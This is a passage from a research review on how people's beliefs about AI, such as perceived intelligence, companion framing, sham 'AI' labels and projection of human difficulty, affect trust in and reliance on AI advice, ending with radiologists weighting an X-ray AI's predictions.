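Those figures give a rough estimate of how well participants told good advice from bad. Each question had two possible answers, so whenever a participant disagreed with the advice, exactly one of them was right, and each was right about half the time. For accuracy to rise by only 0.4 points, participants must have switched in about 60% of the cases where the advice was right and 57% of the cases where it was wrong. Relative AI reliance was therefore about 0.60 and relative self-reliance about 0.43. Their sum,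 1.03, is barely above the 1.00 expected by chance.

Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched to its advice more often:

| Rating of ChatGPT | Link with switching to its advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.31 percentage points more per point | 0.15 to 0.46 |
| Experience | 1.04 percentage points less per point | 0.04 to 2.04 less |
| Consciousness (separate analysis) | Correlation of −0.10 | −0.20 to 0.00 |

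Participants who rated ChatGPT's intelligence ten points higher switched about 3 percentage points more often, on average. The 1.04 figure for experience looks larger than it is because the regression included an interaction term, which lets the link between one rating and switching depend on the other rating. If the ratings were entered on their original scale, 1.04 is the drop for someone who thinks ChatGPT has no intelligence at all, and the drop for someone who gave it an average intelligence rating would be about half a point.

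The data gave strong evidence against a positive link between seeing ChatGPT as conscious and taking its advice, but were not enough to tell whether the link was slightly negative or absent. Yet people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious also said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). From a questionnaire alone, it would have seemed that these people rely on it more.

When a survey asks how "human-like" AI is or how close it is to people, one respondent may think of its reasoning and another of its feelings. In this experiment, beliefs about reasoning and beliefs about feelings were related to advice-taking in opposite directions.

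### What the correlation leaves open

The study measured participants' opinions of ChatGPT but did not manipulate them, so those who thought it intelligent may have differed from the rest in other ways that affect advice-taking. One possible difference is self-confidence. Someone who knows little geography has good reason to take advice, and may also be easily impressed by a machine that seems to know some. The regression included only the ratings of ChatGPT. It did not include participants' self-confidence, which had a stronger link with reliance than ratings of the AI did in Spitzer and Holstein's study. Some people may also be more agreeable, and so both give high ratings and accept suggestions.

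Taking the advice could also have affected the ratings. About half the participants did the quiz first, and a person who has just changed nine answers on ChatGPT's advice has a motive to call it intelligent. The average intelligence rating was similar whether people rated ChatGPT after the quiz (60) or before it (58). But the quiz could have raised the ratings of people who switched often and lowered the ratings of those who seldom did, which would produce a correlation without changing the average. A better test would be to compare the strength of the correlation among people who rated ChatGPT before the quiz with its strength among those who rated it afterwards.

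The intelligence ratings also partly reflect an expectation that ChatGPT would know the answers, because a population quiz mostly requires memory and knowledge. That expectation was sensible, since the real ChatGPT would probably have scored far above 62%. Participants who believed the label relied too much on the advice because the experimenters had misled them about its source.

Beliefs about a specific task show a similar pattern. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people gave an AI's recommendation more weight when they believed the AI was more accurate, and less weight when they were more confident in their own first opinion. The results were more mixed in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), where participants planned events and could ask a generative AI for advice. Those who thought AI was helpful for planning events asked more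 often, but they didn't rely more on the advice once they had it. Participants gave their opinions of AI's helpfulness only at the end, so using the AI may have shaped those opinions.

If that result holds elsewhere, a person's opinion of AI may affect whether they consult a chatbot more than what they do with its answer. A physician's general opinion of AI would then matter less when a hospital system automatically flags a clot than when she has to choose to consult a chatbot.

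### Videos about machines, tools and companions

Random assignment avoids most of these problems because the groups that hear different accounts of AI should be alike on average in self-confidence, agreeableness and everything else. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 US adults with no special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos about LLMs or no video. One video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three videos lasted under five minutes and had the same narrator and introduction.

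The companion video led viewers to credit LLMs with more mental ability. They rated LLMs' cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, at 5.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62. But they trusted LLM output least (4.31), while viewers of the tool video trusted it most (4.77).

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and also measured reliance. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, with help from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contained contradictions. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but participants in all four groups agreed with Theta about equally often: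 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 74.4% after the tool video, 75.1% after the machine video and 75.8% after no video.

The experiment was too small to show that beliefs about LLMs don't affect reliance. Participants who gave LLMs higher ratings for cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often, as expected from Colombatto's results. Each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing. If that correlation were entirely causal, the companion video, which raised the ratings by about half a point, should have raised agreement by about one and a half percentage points. An effect of that size would have been very hard to detect, because the margin of error on each group's agreement rate was around five percentage points. The results do make a large effect of the videos unlikely.

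The machine video had one effect on reliance. Everyone agreed with Theta less when it contradicted itself, but the drop was steeper after this video (from 87% to 57%) than for participants overall (from 85% to 62%). Chen and colleagues see this as healthy scepticism. Doubting self-contradictory answers is sensible, but it did not help participants find the truth in this experiment, because those answers were right as often as the others. Participants overall got about 45% of the questions right whether or not Theta contradicted itself, which is worse than guessing.

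Using Theta also changed some people's beliefs. Among those who saw the companion video, people who rated LLMs' cognitive capacities after the eight questions gave them 5.41, compared with 5.83 from people who rated them before. This fall was nearly as large as the rise the video had produced in the first experiment. Among those who saw the tool video, ratings were also lower after the questions (4.79) than before (5.33). Experience with a system can therefore change what people believe about LLMs, which is one more reason not to assume that Colombatto's correlation reflects influence in only one direction.

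### Smaller cues and a chatbot's motives

Subtler messages have had less effect. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) gave 529 people news stories that described LLMs either in human terms or as computation. The wording did not affect the mental capacities they attributed to LLMs. Participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but not above adults. The message may have been weaker than in Chen's experiment, where the companion video made an explicit case for LLMs as social partners. A news story with a few human metaphors resembles many that participants have already read. Stone measured beliefs, so the result does not directly show whether the wording affects reliance.

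Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tried to change people's beliefs about an AI assistant's ability by having it perform more tasks. In July 2026 they had 270 Reddit users read a post about COVID-19 vaccines with the assistant beside it. For some users the assistant only summarised the post, while for others it also suggested topic tags and checked facts. Half of each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant produced its output.

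People who saw three functions noticed that the assistant did more, but they did not reliably think it was more intelligent or trust its ability, honesty or goodwill more. The explanation did not make people think the assistant was more intelligent either. Mao and colleagues did not measure whether people relied on the assistant.

Their results also illustrate how a correlation may overstate an effect. The extra functions made the assistant seem more versatile (standardised coefficient 0.39), and people who found it more versatile also found it more intelligent (0.60). If both links were causal, the extra functions should have raised perceived intelligence by about 0.39 × 0.60, or 0.23. The effect in the randomised comparison was 0.13, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the true effect is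 smaller than 0.23, but part of the link between perceived versatility and perceived intelligence may just reflect a favourable overall impression of the assistant.

Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, tested beliefs about an AI's motives rather than its ability. The researchers told each participant that a conversational AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, and then had them all talk to the same AI. People who perceived it as caring also found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and more effective. The effects were stronger with a more sophisticated AI model, and the researchers describe a feedback loop in which the user and the AI reinforced the user's first impression.

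This is good evidence that an introduction can affect how people experience an AI, including how well they think it performs. But the researchers' statements were about the AI's motives, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people come to believe that AI is more capable. Its main comparison is also partly between people who perceived different motives, and people were not randomly assigned to believe what the researchers told them.

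### When people think an AI is helping

In a placebo study of AI, researchers tell people that an AI is supporting them when it isn't, and compare their results with those of either other people or the same people without the supposed support. Companies do something similar when they exaggerate the AI in their products, a practice called "AI washing" that has led to legal action in finance. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) tested AI washing with a computer mouse.

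The 28 participants, all students, used the same ordinary mouse under three conditions. In one, they knew it was ordinary. In another, the researchers told them that predictive AI was smoothing their movements. In the remaining condition, the researchers told them that an AI was adjusting the cursor using signals from their body, and had them rest their left hand on a sensor that recorded nothing. The researchers also staged a small setup error to make the predictive AI more believable. No participant suspected the deception.

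The task was to click on targets of different sizes at different distances. Its difficulty, in bits, comes from a standard formula called Fitts' law:

$$\text{difficulty} = \log_2\left(\frac{2 \times \text{distance}}{\text{width}}\right)$$

A target 1 cm wide and 16 cm away has a difficulty of 5 bits, because twice the distance divided by the width is 32, or 2⁵. Someone who hits it in 0.9 seconds manages about 5.6 bits per second. The researchers also adjusted the width for the spread of each person's clicks, so that the measure would reflect accuracy as well as speed.

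| Measure | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance, before use (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Workload, after use (0 to 100) | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| Usability, after use (0 to 100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |
| Speed and accuracy (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Wrong clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Only participants' expectations clearly changed. The biosensor's lower usability score was significant on one statistical test but not on the test better suited to the data, and the score may have been lower simply because the strap on the left hand was a nuisance. In interviews, some participants described the "predictive AI" mouse as smoother or faster, though one wondered, "Maybe I was just more practised." With 28 people, the study had a good chance of detecting medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones. The question about expectations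 also asked participants to compare each mouse with the others, which may have encouraged them to favour the ones with AI.

The earlier placebo studies that von Felten and colleagues summarise had less uniform results. In an experiment by Thomas Kosch and colleagues, people with sham AI support rated their own performance higher both before and after the task, but did not perform better. In other work, players found a game more immersive when they thought it involved AI. Some studies found that people reacted faster with sham support, while others found that they made no fewer errors. Believing that AI is involved changes people's expectations fairly dependably and sometimes changes their experience of using the system, but the evidence on performance is mixed.

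None of those outcomes measures reliance, because a mouse gives no advice that a person could reject. An experiment by Leffrang and Mueller, which von Felten and colleagues also cite, comes closer to measuring it. Labeling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed people's perceptions of the model but not their use of its advice. Markus Langer and colleagues found that people judged a system more competent when it was called AI than when it was called a computer, but for some uses the AI label made them trust it less.

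### Two experiments on AI that predicts people

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) found that a supposed AI's predictions can change people's choices. They adapted Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about prediction. Participants could take both of two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

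No AI had predicted anything, but in an experiment with 601 people, 42% to 45% gave up the guaranteed dollar when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15% when they thought the contents were random. In another experiment with 200 people, the corresponding figures were 41% and 26%.

The AI changed what people did, but differences in how accurate they thought it was don't explain who changed. If p is the chance that the AI predicts correctly, a person who treats their own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted would expect 3p dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from both boxes. Box B alone is then the better choice only if p is above two-thirds. Participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which is below that threshold, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both.

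Naito and Shirado compared an AI with chance, which is a bigger contrast than between a more capable and a less capable AI. When they used written scenarios and added human experts, the experts had a larger effect than the AI. People took the equivalent of Box B alone in 37% of cases with an expert's prediction, 27% with an AI's and 11% with none. Predictions by any apparent authority may therefore influence people in much the same way. A forecast of someone's own choice also differs from advice about a patient or an investment, where the facts don't depend on what the adviser expects the person to do.

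In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people play an investment game, then gave them invented predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology or a personality test. People with a more positive attitude to AI rated its predictions as more valid. Each additional point on an attitude scale from 4 to 40 went with a rating 0.04 points higher on a seven-point scale. People with stronger paranormal beliefs also rated the AI's predictions as more valid.

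Whether the prediction was favourable mattered far more than people's attitudes to AI. People randomly assigned an unfavourable prediction rated it 1.19 points less valid than people assigned a favourable one rated theirs. To match that difference, two people would have to be 30 points apart on the attitude scale, which is most of its range. An investor's willingness to believe an AI may therefore depend less on her opinion of AI than on whether its prediction is favourable to her, although Lee and colleagues measured how credible people found the predictions, not whether they acted on them.

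### From a message to a decision

A public claim about AI affects decisions at work through several steps, and the evidence for those steps is uneven. Messages can change beliefs, at least for the length of an experiment. The companion video did so in two different groups of participants, while news wording and extra functions had little or no effect on how intelligent people thought AI was. Chen and colleagues did not test how long the change lasts or whether repeated messages add up. Hearing for years that human-level AI is coming may have changed people's beliefs much more than five minutes in an experiment can.

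Researchers have paid less attention to how people apply a general view of AI when they judge one system on one task. Claims that a computer mouse had AI support raised people's expectations of it, but those claims were already about the task rather than about AI in general. Human projection may play a part, but none of these experiments tested it.

More evidence supports the step from trust to reliance, but nearly all of it is correlational. In Colombatto's experiment, how often people switched correlated at 0.58 with their stated trust in ChatGPT's advice on the quiz and at 0.41 with their general trust in it. Trust may also affect whether people check the AI's claims. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who trusted the AI less made more use of the underlying evidence, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."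 Most measures of reliance record only the final answer and would miss this checking, which may prevent errors by physicians and lawyers.

Only two of the experiments described here, the one with the companion, tool and machine videos and the one that labelled a statistical model "AI", used random assignment to test the whole route from beliefs about AI to reliance on advice. Neither found an overall change in reliance. In none of the experiments were some people told that human-level AI was near and others that it was far off, before measuring whether they followed an AI's advice. None recruited clinicians, lawyers or financial professionals to make decisions in their own field.

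An experiment that did both would need to be large. If a message raised physicians' ratings of AI's intelligence by 10 points out of 100, slightly more than the companion video achieved relative to its scale, and if Colombatto's correlation were entirely causal and held for physicians, they would switch to the AI's advice about 3 percentage points more often. But switching rates vary widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 37 points in each half of the population quiz. With that much variation, an experiment would need more than 2,000 physicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Measuring how each physician responds to advice both before and after the message would reduce that number, because the comparison would account for existing differences between physicians.

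## Judging AI by what is hard for humans

Most people know far more about other people than about any AI system. When they guess what an AI can do, many assume that it finds the same things hard as people do, a habit called human projection. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, built a model of this habit and tested it in experiments. Projection may explain how people get from a general view of AI to a judgement about one task. For example, someone who reads that AI has solved Olympiad problems may be sure it can check an invoice, because a person who could solve those problems could also check an invoice.

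### What one answer reveals about ability

Dreyfuss and Raux start with a model of how people judge each other, in which each person has a single level of ability in a subject. More able people succeed more often at any task, and everyone succeeds less often at harder tasks. Succeeding at a hard task is therefore better evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one, and failing an easy task is better evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Designers of school tests use similar models to estimate a student's ability.

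Suppose a new colleague is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong colleagues get 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard cases right, while weak ones get 70% and 10%. If the newcomer gets an easy case wrong, Bayes' rule gives the chance that they are strong:

$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{easy failure}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.30} \approx 0.14$$

An observer can apply the same calculation to each of the other three results to work out how well the newcomer should do next.

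| Result observed | Chance the colleague is strong | Expected success on the next easy case | Expected success on the next hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 83% | 35% |
| Easy failure | 14% | 74% | 17% |
| Hard failure | 31% | 78% | 25% |
| Easy success | 58% | 84% | 39% |
| Hard success | 86% | 91% | 53% |

This is sound reasoning about a colleague. Projection enters when people apply it to an AI and use human difficulty in place of the AI's own:

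$$\text{perceived difficulty} = \lambda \times \text{difficulty for humans} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{difficulty for the AI}$$

Here λ ranges from 0, for someone who judges the AI only by what is hard for AI, to 1, for someone who judges it only by what is hard for humans.

Suppose the newcomer is an AI whose errors are unrelated to how hard a case is for humans. A strong system gets 90% of all cases right and a weak one 60%. The chance that the system is strong is 20% after any failure and 60% after any success. An observer who used the numbers for colleagues would put that chance too low after a failure on an easy case (14%) and too high after a failure on a hard one (31%). The largest mistake would follow a success on a hard case, when the observer would put the chance at 86% instead of 60%.

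### Do AI errors follow human difficulty?

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to ChatGPT and to people recruited online. They defined each problem's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on the GPT-3.5 model, got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. People missed about 5% of the easiest tenth of the problems and 79% of the hardest tenth, while ChatGPT missed roughly a fifth at every level of difficulty.

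Dreyfuss and Raux tested GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and it is long out of date. They also tried GPT-4 and Google's Bard on the same problems. Difficulty is defined so that people's success rate falls by one percentage point for each extra point of difficulty. Bard's fell by about 0.3 points and GPT-4's by about 0.1. Human difficulty explained only about 2% of the variation in which problems Bard got right, and about 1% for GPT-4. Both models did slightly worse on problems that were harder for people, but anyone using human difficulty to predict which problems the models would miss would have done badly.

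Those models are old too. Several models reportedly got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, so a school test would probably now produce too few errors to show any pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux also cite a 2024 study by Tianbao Xie and colleagues, in which AI agents operating computers often struggled with tasks that people find simple and managed some that people find demanding. None of this evidence can show how closely current models' errors follow human difficulty, which may differ between mathematics tests and medical notes.

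Projecting human difficulty onto an AI misleads people only to the extent that the AI's errors don't follow human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias because someone who knows little about a system needs a starting assumption, and learning about each task separately could take so long that they would miss out on a useful tool.

### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

In their first experiment on beliefs, participants each solved ten of these problems. For each problem, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had got it right, and 222 others estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate predictions.

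Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right but only 65% of the hardest. Their expectations fell by 0.32 points for each extra point of difficulty, about half as steeply as their expectations of human performance (0.65). ChatGPT's actual accuracy barely changed with difficulty, so participants expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Their average expectation was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 82%, so a survey that measured only expectations of overall accuracy would have found them very well calibrated.

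The slope for ChatGPT may be gentler because participants thought of it as someone who is very good at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux found almost the same slope (0.35) among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people. So the gentler slope doesn't necessarily mean that people only half believe ChatGPT finds the same things hard as humans do.

The researchers then told participants whether ChatGPT had solved another problem, and participants revised their prediction of whether it would solve a hard one. As the model predicts, success on a hard problem raised expectations more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one. Based on the study's coefficients, the difference was about 13 percentage points for successes and 5 for failures.

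Dreyfuss and Raux raise a simpler possible explanation for part of the 13 points. Participants always had to make predictions about a hard problem, and success on one hard problem may seem relevant to another just because the two are alike. After failures, similarity would work against the effect of ability, which could be why the difference was smaller.

### All-or-nothing adoption

Human projection can also affect which tasks people hand to an AI. For example, an AI might get 66% of cases right, whether people find them easy or hard, while observers judge it by the accuracy of strong and weak colleagues. An observer who sees it only on hard cases will think it is strong, because 66% is better than even a strong colleague would manage. They will then overtrust it on easy cases, expecting it to get 95% right, which is 29 points too high. An observer who sees it only on easy cases will think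 it is weak, because 66% is worse than a weak colleague would manage. They will then undertrust it on hard cases, expecting it to get 10% right, which is 56 points too low.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove a more general version of this. In their model, someone who projects fully never settles on using AI for hard tasks and people for easy ones, or the reverse. If the AI beats people at hard tasks, the user infers that it has more ability and must beat them at easy tasks too. If it does worse than people at easy tasks, the user infers that it must also do worse at hard ones and stops using it. This can last indefinitely, because someone who doesn't use the AI won't see evidence that it has become good.

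In one experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI. After each decision, they saw whether the one they chose had solved the problem. People got 78% of the grade-school problems right and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI got 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI.

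For about half the participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and seemed to type its answers. The others saw it presented as a "black box" with no human features, which Dreyfuss and Raux expected to reduce projection.

| Final choice | Human-like AI | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| People for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 55% | 73% |

The black box also lowered participants' initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in how many used it for everything remained when Dreyfuss and Raux accounted for that. They had found a similar difference in an earlier sample of 309 people, but in that sample the black box did not lead more people to the best choice. They attributed this to participants misjudging which problems were hard, and labelled the problems by school level in the next sample. The evidence that the black box improved decisions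 therefore comes only from the later, smaller sample.

Most participants did not behave as the theory says a full projector would. Even with Morgan, 55% divided the work correctly. Using the AI for everything was also a fairly small mistake here. On 20 problems, the best division would yield 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for people alone. Refusing the AI would have lost more than three times as many right answers as using it for everything, though that depends on the success rates the researchers chose.

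### A parenting chatbot's strange mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData that answers questions about pregnancy and young children. Dewey first summarised parenting books and articles as a set of questions and answers, which the ParentData team then checked. It matches each new question to one in that set, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to the wrong question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one, or which brand of baby food is best. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily give the first by mistake.

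The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey, three with useful answers and two with useless ones. One group saw mistakes that other parents had rated as reasonable, and the other saw equally useless mistakes rated as less reasonable. The less reasonable mistakes reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more, and their trust by 75% more. When participants were offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

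Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey. That is about 6 and 15 people, so the effect on actual use is much less certain than the effect on which link people chose.

The experiment shows that people react to how humanlike an error seems, but it gives weaker evidence that the parents misjudged Dewey. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that they did, because most of Dewey's answers were very useful and a strange mistake is a poorer guide to its ability than to a person's. However, a parent who had seen a chatbot confuse car seats with baby food, and who had good articles as an alternative, could have chosen the articles without judging Dewey as they would a person.

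### Carrying a judgement to another subject

A single level of ability makes most sense within a subject such as mathematics. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how far people extend their judgements across subjects. Their "human generalisation function" describes how strongly a person believes a model will answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another.

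Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, business, literature and arithmetic. Participants estimated the chance that an LLM would answer a question correctly, saw an LLM's answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not revise their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model called BERT to find pairs that would lead people to revise their estimates, and used it to select later questions.

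BERT's predictions suggest that people are more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%). BERT also predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect beliefs about a difficult chemistry question, while a wrong answer would be more likely to. That fits Dreyfuss and Raux's model. But a right answer about a television sitcom had little predicted effect on beliefs about arithmetic, so people don't seem to treat all knowledge as one ability.

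Because of these habits, a more capable model can give its users worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one LLM that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all calculus, and so get wrong answers to single-variable problems that they would never have given the first model.

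To test this on real models, they scored how well people's beliefs would match each model's answers:

$$\text{score} = y\,b + \alpha\,(1 - y)(1 - b)$$

Here *b* is the believed chance that the model will be right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight α sets how much a wrong answer matters. With α at 1, right and wrong answers count equally. With α at 99, the score suits a user who would rely on the model only if they were at least 99% sure it was right, as someone might for medical advice.

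Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 had the highest average score when errors counted equally (0.569) and the lowest when they counted 99 times as much (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence where mistakes are costly. The evidence for this is thin, because GPT-4 scored only 0.013 below the best model in the high-stakes setting (0.392). The comparison also used just 500 sampled pairs of questions and relied on BERT's predictions of what people would think. All eight models are now obsolete, though the method would work just as well on new ones.

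In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied people using one AI for several tasks in a row. They had 240 US adults check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures, in random order. For each of the ten items in a task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel items and 90% of the picture items.

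Participants carried their impression of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Some of this link could exist because some people rate every AI highly. But in an analysis that left out participants' earlier ratings, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted their starting rating in the next. Since the order of tasks was random, this suggests that experience in one task affected expectations in another.

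Biswas and colleagues consider it rational to judge an AI afresh on each unrelated task. That seems too strict, because all three tasks appeared to involve the same AI, and a user might reasonably infer that a system that is bad at grammar is badly made. This inference was useless in the experiment only because the researchers had set the AI's accuracy on each task separately.

Participants were also slow to correct their impressions, changing their beliefs within a task by only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. These beliefs affected reliance. When Biswas and colleagues considered beliefs and self-confidence together, a 10-point higher rating of the AI raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21%, and 10 points less self-confidence raised them by about 17%. In Spitzer and Holstein's study, where participants got no feedback, self-confidence affected reliance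 more than ratings of the AI did.

### When easy mistakes made little difference

If people assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, they should be less willing to use a tool that fails at easy tasks than one that fails at hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find this expected difference in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

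In one experiment, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. They earned $0.50 for each success. A computer drew a random price each time, and participants got the tool at that price if they had bid at least as much. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so the bids measure reliance with real money.

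More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

This is good evidence against a large effect on reliance in this setting, but a modest one could still exist. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about $0.05, which is nearly as much as the drop from one error to five. Easy errors did lower participants' general expectations of how useful AI is to them more than hard errors. After five errors, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less if the errors had been on easy diagrams. Anthis and colleagues found that pattern in an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

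The conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux may be smaller than it looks. Participants in their prediction experiment learned about one answer, while Anthis's participants saw ten, with the errors grouped at one end of the scale. That pattern is easy to learn, and someone who has learned it no longer needs to guess based on what humans find hard. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may be comfortable with an AI that fails in ways humans don't, as long as they can see where it fails. The average bids could also hide opposite reactions. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones, which could leave their average bid unchanged.

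### Whether professionals project too

None of these experiments tested professionals on advice in their own field. Dreyfuss and Raux mention two studies of trained people at work. In one, consultants with access to GPT-4 did worse when they misjudged whether it could do a task. In the other, radiologists gave an AI's predictions the wrong weight. Either result could have occurred without human projection.

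Expertise could make projection stronger or weaker. A radiologist knows better than a layperson which scans are easy, so she may judge software harshly for missing a fracture that any student would spot. She might then ignore it on subtle fractures, where she needs the most help. A physician who sees an LLM solve a case that puzzled his colleagues might stop checking the drug doses it suggests. But professionals often use the same tool hundreds of times. If they find out when it was wrong, they may learn its particular weaknesses, as Anthis's participants could. Many never find out, or find out only months later, and Biswas and colleagues found that participants updated slowly even though they saw the right answer every time.

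A direct test would be to give radiologists two tools with the same overall accuracy, one that misses obvious fractures and one that misses subtle ones, and count how often the radiologists override each tool when it is right.

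## Radiologists reading images with AI

In one experiment, radiologists reading chest X-rays gave an accurate AI too little weight, and its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. In another, radiologists misread most of the mammograms for which a supposed AI suggested the wrong answer. These results can both be true because the radiologists had different reasons to trust the AI and the researchers measured reliance in different ways.

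### An AI more accurate than most of its users

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various abnormalities and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray either alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

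The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that estimates the probability of each finding from the X-ray alone. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five specialist chest radiologists, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The best possible combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

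When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their answers came no closer, on average, to those of the specialists, whereas seeing the clinical history brought them 4% closer. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI.

This average combines gains and losses. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that nothing was there. Underreliance alone cannot explain the losses, because a radiologist who moves too little toward the right answer still ends up closer to it than if she had not moved at all.

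### How much weight the AI got

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule. They worked in odds, which are the probability that something is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Their model of a radiologist's report is:

$$\log(\text{reported odds}) = b \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio}) + d \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

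The "own odds" come from the radiologist's reading without AI. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the AI's prediction is as evidence. It is how many times more often the AI makes that prediction for patients who have the abnormality than for patients who don't. The ideal reader gives both terms full weight, so *b* and *d* both equal 1. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation neglect" for a *b* smaller than *d*, which means the radiologist underweights the AI's evidence relative to her own. They use "automation bias" for a *b* larger than *d*, which is narrower than the term's usual meaning.

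Estimating the weights requires knowing what each radiologist would have thought without the AI, so the researchers used the 68 participants who read the same cases both with and without it. Some had at least two weeks between readings of the same case, and others read each case first without the AI and then with it. A machine-learning model then estimated the correct probability from the radiologist's own reading and the AI's prediction.

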